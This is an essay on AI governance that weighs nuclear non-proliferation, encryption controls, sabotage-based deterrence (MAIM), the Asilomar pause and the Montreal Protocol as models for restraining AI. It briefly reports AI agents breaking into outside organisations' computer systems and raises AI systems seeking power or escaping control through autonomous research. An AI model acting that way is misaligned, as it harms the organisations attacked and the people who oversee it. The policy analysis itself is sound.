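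Hatz is right that a case can be useful even if it differs from AI, but her sample cannot show how often the nuclear case is useful. She left out works that discuss the comparison without studying a nuclear case in enough depth, so most of the writers she reviewed had already decided that nuclear history was worth consulting. A government that wants to copy a nuclear control also has to find out whether the mechanism that makes it work exists for AI.

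### Scarce material and conspicuous plants

A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither is widely available. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, so a government has to concentrate it in industrial plants that are hard to hide. This gives other governments several chances to intervene. Suppliers can refuse to sell materials and equipment, intelligence agencies can look for secret plants, and inspectors can check a plant's stock against its records. In simplified form, they calculate

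$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{received} - \text{sent out} - \text{closing stock}$$

If a plant began the year with 500 kilograms, received 200, sent out 180 and finished with 510, 10 kilograms are missing. The owner has to explain whether this is a measurement error or something worse.

President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), only ten states have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. It is hard to say how much of this was due to controls on materials, because treaties, the stigma attached to nuclear weapons and the cost of building them also discouraged states from acquiring them, and we can't observe what would have happened without inspections.

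*Compute*, the hardware and processing used to train and run AI systems, is the closest thing in AI to fissile material. How far the comparison holds depends on whether outsiders can detect, withhold and count compute.

Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But the data centres that train the largest models cost billions of dollars and give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that owners cannot easily put these centres underground. Outsiders therefore have a good chance of finding the largest projects, but a much poorer chance of finding small ones.

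For now, a few companies could withhold the best chips. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), describe how one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. A developer without the best chips can also use a larger number of worse ones, whereas a government without fissile material has no substitute for building a nuclear bomb.

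Inspectors could count chips much as they weigh uranium, but the count would reveal less. The processing that goes into training a model is roughly

$$C = n \times r \times t$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ is how many calculations each performs per day, and $t$ is the number of days. A company can do the same training with 100,000 chips in 10 days or 10,000 chips in 100 days. Someone who diverts uranium from a power station leaves a gap in the accounts. Someone who trains a forbidden model can do it on chips that inspectors have already counted, without moving any of them. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips had been doing, which is much closer to monitoring a factory's output than to weighing its raw materials.

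Verifying an AI agreement may still be possible. Hatz cites a 2023 study of nuclear arms control by Baker, who argues that it could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. That would require inspectors to focus on chips and governments to develop the methods and institutions in advance.

### Why limits on compute loosen over time

The amount of fissile material needed for a simple bomb depends mainly on physics and has not changed much. But the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls whenever researchers find better methods. If it halved every year, for example, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in five years, even if chips never improved.

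A fixed limit would then miss dangerous models after a few years. If officials kept lowering it, they would eventually have to inspect universities and ordinary companies. The same trend has already made rivals' progress harder to predict. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less to develop than leading American models. Arnold recounts in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted they were surprised.

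A more basic problem is that AI models can be copied. What a model learns in training is stored as a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*. A thief who copies the weights can make more copies while the owner keeps the original, whereas a thief who takes enriched uranium gets a fixed quantity and leaves the owner with less. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who developed the case for controlling compute, accept that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

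The theft of ideas has a parallel in nuclear history, since Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord infers that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, an AI project's key ideas would leak and its rivals would remain close behind. But the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium after obtaining the secrets, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it.

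The developer of an *open model* publishes its weights, so nobody has to steal them. If open models reach a given ability some months after the best closed ones, controls on training delay the general spread of that ability by about that many months. Horowitz and Kahn add that open models may already be good enough for most business, criminal and core military functions, so a government might not need the best chips to get what it wants.

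A delay of a few months can still be valuable if people use it. Anthropic relied on such a delay when it held back Mythos Preview and gave its partners time to repair their software. Nuclear controls had the much more ambitious goal of keeping most governments from ever having the weapon. Compute controls seem able to help delay the spread of the largest models, but they are unlikely to keep most governments from ever having them.

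### What happened when the US controlled encryption

Encryption shows what can happen when a government tries to control something people can copy. In the 1970s American academics invented public key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. The US National Security Agency (NSA) feared its spread would make foreign communications harder to intercept. As Vermeer recounts, the agency first tried to end government funding for the research. It then warned an engineering society that a symposium on the subject would break the rules on arms exports. The press portrayed this as harassment, and Congress held hearings.

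The agency did better when it began to discuss the issue openly. In 1979 it agreed with academic and scientific bodies that some review of research was legitimate but should have limits. The agreement did not last. For the next two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions. Companies generally could not sell strong encryption abroad unless authorised officials could obtain a spare key. Meanwhile banks, online shops and hospitals came to need secure communication. A 1996 report from the National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Court cases and new legislation weakened the controls, and within a few years they had largely gone.

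The controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users, who may have worried the agency most, could get it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. Engineers also built an option for weak, "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, where it was still causing security problems in 2015 and 2023.

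This failure happened because encryption consisted of knowledge and software, which anybody could copy and run on an ordinary computer. The same is true of open AI models small enough for ordinary computers, but not of training the largest models. Encryption is therefore a good guide to what would happen if governments tried to recall published weights, but a poor one to whether they could restrict the largest data centres. Vermeer thinks the security risks of encryption were probably smaller than those people fear from AI. Greater danger might make governments willing to sacrifice more for control, but it would not make models harder to copy.

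### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies and lists the features that he thinks affected how people governed them. He considers genetic engineering as it was in 1975.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
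| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that something like the International Atomic Energy Agency may suit AI that could cause broad harm, takes substantial resources to develop, and depends on physical assets that officials can monitor. Governments would also have to agree on which risks to avoid. If AI poses minimal risks, they could leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as the United States largely did with the internet. The hardest case is AI that is dangerous but easy to develop. For such AI, Vermeer warns against aggressive controls of the kind used for encryption and prefers shared norms like those biologists developed, though he admits that people may never agree on them.

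This is more useful than asking which technology AI resembles, because AI is many products. A single product can also meet Vermeer's conditions for nuclear-style control at first and fail them later. A model that only a few companies can train this year might require modest resources in five years if methods improve as in the example above, and it would be no less dangerous. A government that adopted such controls would need to decide at the start what to do when they stopped working.

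### The case against non-proliferation

Horowitz and Kahn think that the whole framework is wrong, for three reasons. First, AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and matters to international politics mainly because of weapons. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they withhold fissile material. Third, AI's strategic value rises gradually with its performance, whereas acquiring even a crude nuclear bomb changes how others treat a government.

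They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Export controls on chips instead give the country imposing them some time before competitors catch up. They would rather improve existing bodies that set standards for products and services, and they think working on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from them.

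Much of this is convincing about AI in general. The best reply is that someone could accept all of it and still want strict control over a few of the largest training runs. Most uses of AI don't involve those runs, just as most uses of radiation in hospitals have nothing to do with bombs. For such narrow controls, AI's wide usefulness matters less and the concentrated supply of chips matters more. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might give its creator a lasting advantage. That would remove the difference they see in strategic value, though they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

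They also compare AI with physics doctorates, which can help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction but which nobody regulates as weapons. This comparison is weaker because a physicist takes years to train and may then refuse to help, whereas a developer can give millions of people access to the same AI system in a day.

Their point about degrees also assumes that the nuclear line was clearer than it was. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises centered on disputes over where peaceful use ended and dangerous use began. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate those lines. The lack of an obvious line for AI is therefore a weaker objection than it looks, although nuclear negotiators at least had a fixed material to discuss.

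The objection about time is the hardest to answer. Even a narrow control on large training runs works only until others can get the same results with fewer chips, so its supporters need to name something worth doing in the meantime.

### Hiroshima and the long wait for controls

Several writers in Hatz's review think AI lacks the agreement about danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. This view may lead people to expect governments to control AI soon after a first disaster. But Röhrlich says it is "too simple" to claim that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought the spread was impossible to prevent.

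The first attempt at international control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other historians also blame growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

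The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. President Eisenhower had proposed it in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, partly to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. Röhrlich argues that he also wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate and to shape the new world order. Vermeer adds that the initiative probably accelerated the spread of weapons, even though it produced many of the most important parts of today's nuclear controls.

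The main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, took still longer. It came into force in 1970, about 25 years after nuclear weapons arrived, according to McNamara (2024) in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. Boudreaux and colleagues say the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else.

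If that is right, the shock mattered less than the later shared interest, and effective controls may not follow an AI disaster for a long time. By the same reasoning, controls are possible without an AI Hiroshima. The United States and China could discover a shared interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists before anybody has used one. But a 25-year delay would weaken controls on compute more than it weakened nuclear controls, because a bomb in 1970 still needed fissile material.

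### From mutual destruction to mutual sabotage

A government that cannot keep a technology from its rivals may try to deter them from using it. The reasoning behind *mutual assured destruction* (MAD) has four steps.

1. Each of two rivals has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other.
2. Enough of them would survive a surprise attack, for example on submarines, for the victim to destroy the attacker.
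3. The victim would know who had attacked and might well retaliate.
4. Both governments understand this, so neither expects to gain by attacking first.

In the simplest version, a government gains from attacking only if

$$G > p \times D$$

where $G$ is what it would win, $p$ is the chance of retaliation and $D$ is the damage that retaliation would do. In invented units, suppose that it would win 100 and that retaliation would cost it 100,000. Even a 0.2% chance of retaliation then produces an expected loss of 200, twice the gain. This helps to explain how deterrence can work despite serious doubts about whether a leader would really retaliate.

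Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) adapted this reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called their proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. Rivals could not trust its promises, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. Knowing this, each state would have a reason not to try.

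The sabotage would start with milder actions and escalate. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, mentions cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. To keep the escalation under control, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss their limits, develop ways to verify what rivals are doing, and build data centres far from towns.

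The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He proposed using force to back up an agreement, whereas under the simplest forms of MAIM, governments would make threats without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threats would lead to one.

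MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before anyone can use what it produces. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that the parallel with MAD is only a teaching aid. They therefore reject objections that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation. Their reply is fair, but it also means that MAD's success gives little support to MAIM.

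### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND object that a state which stops its project loses the project, and that a state which suffers sabotage loses roughly the same thing. It might as well continue and hope to escape. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a state gets nothing if it stops. Continuing is worthwhile if

$$(1-q)V - K - qS > 0$$

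where $q$ is the chance that sabotage succeeds, $V$ is the value of winning, $K$ is the cost of the project, and $S$ is any further harm that comes with sabotage. If winning is worth 100, the project costs 10 and there is no further harm, the state should continue unless sabotage is at least 90% likely to succeed. Under MAD, a chance of retaliation well below 1% was enough.

If successful sabotage did a further 50 in harm, a 60% chance would be enough. But only severe attacks could do that much harm, and governments might not carry them out for fear of war. The calculation also assumes that if a state stops, its rivals will stop. A state that expects to lose to a rival if it stops has even more reason to continue.

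Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. The first benefit is doubtful. Suppose protection costs another 10 and lowers the chance of successful sabotage from 80% to 40%. If sabotage causes no further harm, the expected gain from continuing rises from 10 to 40. Protection could therefore make the race more attractive, unless rivals responded with something worse, as Hendrycks and Khoja think they might.

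*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that for deterrence to work, a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage the project. The best defence against theft may also keep out government spies. Hendrycks and colleagues want both to deter rivals and to protect model weights, so their strategy depends on security staying within a narrow range, which developers might pass through quickly.

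Leaders would also have to be willing to act. Several critics, including Peter Wildeford and David Abecassis, doubt that governments would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology as part of their ordinary work. Governments will therefore probably have the means to act, but a president deciding whether to attack another nuclear power faces a much harder decision than an officer who prepares the attack.

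### Knowing how close a rival is

A government that plans to stop a rival in time has to know how far the rival has got. Arnold thinks this need is MAIM's greatest weakness. Spies can watch chips and data centres, but the decisive advance might be a new algorithm, as DeepSeek's success suggested. Progress could also come in sudden bursts or be spread across many laboratories. At least a dozen in the United States were developing advanced models in 2025. Spying to judge a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its work, so it could increase the tension it was supposed to relieve.

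Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China bought huge numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud service, American officials might mistake the purchase for a race to superintelligence and attack. If the officials missed a real breakthrough, they might act too late. Each side would also know that the other might strike on poor evidence, which would give both a reason to strike first.

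Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real emergencies were rare. Suppose that a rival is truly close to superintelligence in 2% of the reviews that analysts carry out. Suppose also that they raise an alarm in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the others. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 16\%$$

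About five alarms in six would be false. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, the analysts would have to raise alarms in fewer than 2% of harmless cases.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and inspection would reduce the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports this, finding that the risk of escalation rises both under a deterrence regime and in a race. But their reply works only if inspection starts early. Until then, a policy of attacking projects that look threatening would turn some false alarms into attacks.

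### A line that both sides recognise

A threat also works better if the rival knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold called *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously rather than assisting human researchers. They fear that a state could then leap far ahead or lose control of what it had built. The possibility of such a leap also answers Wildeford and Delaney, who had noted that the United States and China were probably only months apart, so neither seemed likely to gain a decisive lead.

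The definition is clear, but people outside a laboratory would find it hard to apply. Companies can reduce human involvement gradually, and a data centre looks much the same whether or not a person approves each experiment. A nuclear test, by contrast, is a single event that other countries can detect from far away.

Abecassis adds that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections expect the process to take months to years, and that governments could set earlier thresholds if it proved faster. An earlier threshold would leave more time to respond but also rule out more harmless research, which would make states less willing to accept it.

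They also argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Laws likewise use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. But the intact grid, like the lack of disaster at Y2K, is weak evidence that the precaution worked, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Vague laws also rely on courts to decide what "reasonable" means when people disagree, and no court could settle a dispute between the United States and China over whether a training run had gone too far.

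### Knowing who carried out the sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a victim had to know who attacked it in order to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney argue that cyberattacks would often be hard to trace, and Wildeford doubts the overall strategy in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not need attribution, because a sabotaged project is a loss no matter who sabotaged it.

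That answer works for the loss itself but conflicts with another part of their proposal. They want states to begin with mild sabotage to communicate growing concern and show a rival that it has crossed a line. A government can communicate its concern through an attack only if the victim knows who carried it out. If the attack is anonymous, the victim might take it for an accident, or blame and punish the wrong country. Governments would therefore have to reveal themselves for the milder stages to work, which would expose them to the retaliation that secrecy helps them avoid.

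Even if governments solved these problems, the arrangement might not last. *Against racing to AGI* expects better hardware and algorithms to make it temporary, and warns that it would work only if the important decision-makers already believed in it. Several years of stable deterrence might also make AI more dangerous, because rivals would want systems that strongly favoured their own side, and training them to do so could encourage them to seek power. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that deterrence should be a stage on the way to verified agreements. They have an interest in the argument, since Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published their reply, and directs the organisation that funds it. AI Frontiers also published Arnold's criticism.

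### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They start from the danger that states will race because they expect whichever reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption. They draw explicitly on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack had less need to fire them at the first alarm, and its rival had less to gain from attacking.

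Hendrycks and Khoja, however, want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would find threatening. Both sides can find support in nuclear history because MAD required weapons that could survive an attack and cities that remained vulnerable. An advanced data centre is like a missile because it is a source of power that its owner wants to protect, and like a city because it is something valuable that a rival can threaten. Nuclear history alone cannot settle which comparison should guide policy.

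Another possibility is mutual restraint, which Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines with reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive attack. McNamara suggests a Cold War method called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power voluntarily takes a step to reduce risk and keeps trying to persuade others to do the same. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to begin, because it puts less emphasis on military advantage and has less of a lead to lose. Its smaller lead also limits how much it could achieve, since American and Chinese companies could continue as before.

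The choice between sabotage and resilience depends heavily on how much the first state to build superintelligence would gain. If that state could permanently dominate everyone else, its rivals would not be safe even if their own data centres survived. But they would have little reason to risk a war to stop it if they could catch up within months.

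## Whether AI could copy earlier moratoria, treaties and accident investigation

Threats of sabotage are an unusual way to restrain a technology. In more familiar cases, scientists have paused their own research, governments have agreed to give up a family of chemicals, and flying has become safer because investigators found out why aircraft crashed. People have proposed versions of all three for AI. Each worked under particular conditions. Where AI lacks one of those conditions, governments may be able to create it.

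### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course run by the biologist Robert Pollack, who objected that the altered bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz gave up the project, although her supervisor, Paul Berg, saw no real danger at first.

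By 1973 other researchers had made it easy to join DNA from different organisms, producing *recombinant DNA*. The US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Berg to examine the risks. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists who disliked the pause could expect a chance to argue against it within months.

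According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium on recombinant DNA research was the first voluntary one in the history of science, and everyone observed it, though many protested.

The meeting, held in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast, replaced the pause with rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes a system in which precautions had to match the estimated risk of each experiment.

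| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, bacteria or viruses with a reduced ability to multiply outside |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened organisms |
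| Too high for existing precautions | No experiment for now (for example, with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs) |

The organisers relied most on biological barriers. If researchers used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an escape would matter much less. The organisers also wanted the rules to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more. Within a few years, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was relaxing them.

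### Why scientists complied

Nobody enforced the pause on recombinant DNA experiments. The field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees thinks made agreement easier, and the people calling for restraint were among its leaders. Three of the five conference organisers later won Nobel Prizes. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thinks the scientists who called for the pause won the public's trust because they were asking themselves to stop work they had strong reasons to continue.

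Fear of legal consequences and government regulation also encouraged the scientists at Asilomar to restrict their research voluntarily. On the last night of the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if the research harmed someone. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, his talk scared the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Many also expected the government to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.

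Scientists observed the pause without any funding condition requiring it. Public money mattered later. The NIH paid for most of the research, and in 1976 it published guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

The common claim that there was little commercial pressure around Asilomar is only roughly true. Yi shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter calling for the pause. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach in February but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among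 the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Grace reports, seemingly in contrast, that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. Both accounts could be right, since a firm with a reputation and investors to protect may obey a rule while looking for a legal way around it. Genentech did this by making its insulin gene from synthetic DNA, to which the strictest rules did not apply. The insulin race began only after the pause had ended, so the pause never had to withstand the kind of competition that AI companies face.

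Asilomar is also poor evidence that the precautions would have worked, because the feared organisms never appeared. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and Grace notes that the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their makers believed. Grace illustrates the limits of containment with a hypothetical case in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only postpone the expected disaster from one month away to two.

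### What a pause in AI would need

A speaker quoted by Michigan Public (2025) around the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar called it a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all kinds of ways. People who work on AI have invoked it too. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar and published a set of principles. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which no leading company observed.

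Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise this programme for copying the faults of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where a small group of experts decided what everyone else should worry about. The 1975 organisers kept military uses and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, and chose not to invite a biologist who wanted to discuss the social effects. Narrowing the subject probably made agreement easier, but it also means that Asilomar is a much more useful precedent for preventing accidents than for dealing with misuse.

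The pauses AI companies did observe came in 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and announced a broader halt in September after another incident. Anthropic suspended its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. These were sacrifices by firms with strong competitors, and they are evidence against the claim that no company will ever slow down.

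The companies' pauses were still very different from the pause of 1974. Each company stopped only its own work and decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Berg's letter applied to everybody and named experiments that any biologist would recognise. Scientists who waited lost little ground because their rivals were waiting too, whereas a company that pauses alone falls behind once the pause outlasts its lead. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, it can stop for two weeks and remain ahead, but a seven-month pause like the biologists' would leave it four months behind.

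Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Admitting evaluators puts a company at little disadvantage if its rivals refuse. Asilomar's conditions matter when companies try to coordinate their pace, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

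A moratorium may also fail because of one person. Vermeer describes how scientists called for a halt to editing the DNA of human embryos that would become children, after a precise new editing tool made it feasible. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done it anyway. Some other researchers had known of his plans and not stopped him, though a court later sent him to prison for three years. If a single dangerous AI model could cause the harm, a moratorium might fail even with near-universal compliance.

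AI shares some of Asilomar's conditions. Only a few companies can train the largest models, and prominent people in the field have themselves warned of the risks. But no public funder has leverage over all developers, the commercial stakes are high, and there is no agreed list of experiments to avoid.

Governments could create substitutes for some of these. They could make safety rules a condition of public contracts or of access to large data centres, which would give them roughly the leverage that the NIH had. Clear liability for harm might make executives take the risks more seriously, as Dworkin's talk did for the biologists. An exemption from competition law would let rivals agree on a pause without risking prosecution as a cartel.

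Graded containment is easier to borrow, and Anthropic loosely based its AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, on the levels used in biology laboratories. It is harder to find a counterpart to the weakened bacteria that biologists used, which die outdoors. A model that cannot act outside its own computers would be one, and so would a model that never learned anything about making pathogens. But biologists lost nothing important by using weakened bacteria, whereas many customers buy AI agents because they can act in the outside world.

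### How governments gave up CFCs

Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined its consensus. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force the following month, in March 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised the conference, while states made the treaty. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme after joining it, so signing a treaty evidently does little to restrain a government when nobody can detect violations.

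The most successful environmental treaty did not have this problem. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields life on Earth from that same light:

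$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. When governments signed, scientists had measured the ozone loss but had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the treaty, and industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund financed by richer countries helped them switch.

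A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies were also the most likely to make the substitutes. Some substitutes were already on sale (the United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978), but many of those for refrigeration were not ready in 1987. The Montreal Protocol guaranteed a market for them, which helped bring about the substitutes the treaty needed to succeed.

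The treaty also restricted trade. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and to stop buying products such as refrigerators that contained them. A simple model shows why this could draw countries in. Suppose that a country would lose $T$ if it could trade these goods with nobody, that giving up CFCs would cost it $c$, and that members account for a share $m$ of its trade in them. On these considerations alone, it gains by joining when

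$$m \times T > c$$

If $T$ is 20 and $c$ is 5, in invented units, the country should join once members make up more than a quarter of that trade. Each new member raises $m$ for every country still outside. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

Scientists could also detect violations by measuring the air, without inspecting factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen when they should have been falling. They later used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then dropped.

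### What could replace advanced AI

Refrigerator buyers want the appliance to be cold and do not care which gas is inside, so engineers could replace the harmful gas without changing what the customer was buying. Removing the danger from AI is much harder, because it may come from the same ability that the customer is paying for. A model that can design a useful protein could also help someone design a harmful one, and an agent that can run a business unsupervised can also do damage when nobody is overseeing it.

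A substitute for advanced AI would have to do a job people want done without the feature that makes advanced AI dangerous. Such substitutes exist for many jobs. A system that reads medical scans does not need to write software or make plans, so a hospital would lose little by buying a narrow system instead of a general one. A general system could also count as a substitute if developers found a way to train it that gave good reason to expect it to stay under control.

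Neither would satisfy a government that wants AI in order to be stronger than its rivals. No country's security depended on having more CFCs than its neighbours, but a military planner might value an AI system precisely because nobody else had anything as capable. The only adequate substitute for that planner would be confidence that rivals were also doing without, which is a problem of arms control rather than engineering.

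Some CFC substitutes still damaged the ozone layer a little, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to cut in 2016. A safer kind of AI could likewise have its own dangers.

| Condition for the Montreal Protocol | Does advanced AI meet it? | What policy could add |
|---|---|---|
| Measured harm | Only for smaller incidents | Common measurements and compulsory reporting |
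| Few producers | For the largest models, for now | Controls on chips, which would delay newcomers |
| Substitutes | For many narrow tasks, but not for strategic advantage | Research funding and public purchasing |
| Trade measures that reward joining | Not yet as part of a treaty | Access to chips and AI services for members only |
| Violations that outsiders can detect | In part, since large data centres are visible but their use is not | Inspection of how owners use their chips |

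Trade measures look like the most promising part of earlier treaties to copy, but their effect would depend on who joined first. If the United States and China both joined, a country outside the treaty would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips. If only one of them joined, countries outside could trade with the other. Membership might then never grow large enough to draw in the rest, and members would have given up some sales for little benefit.

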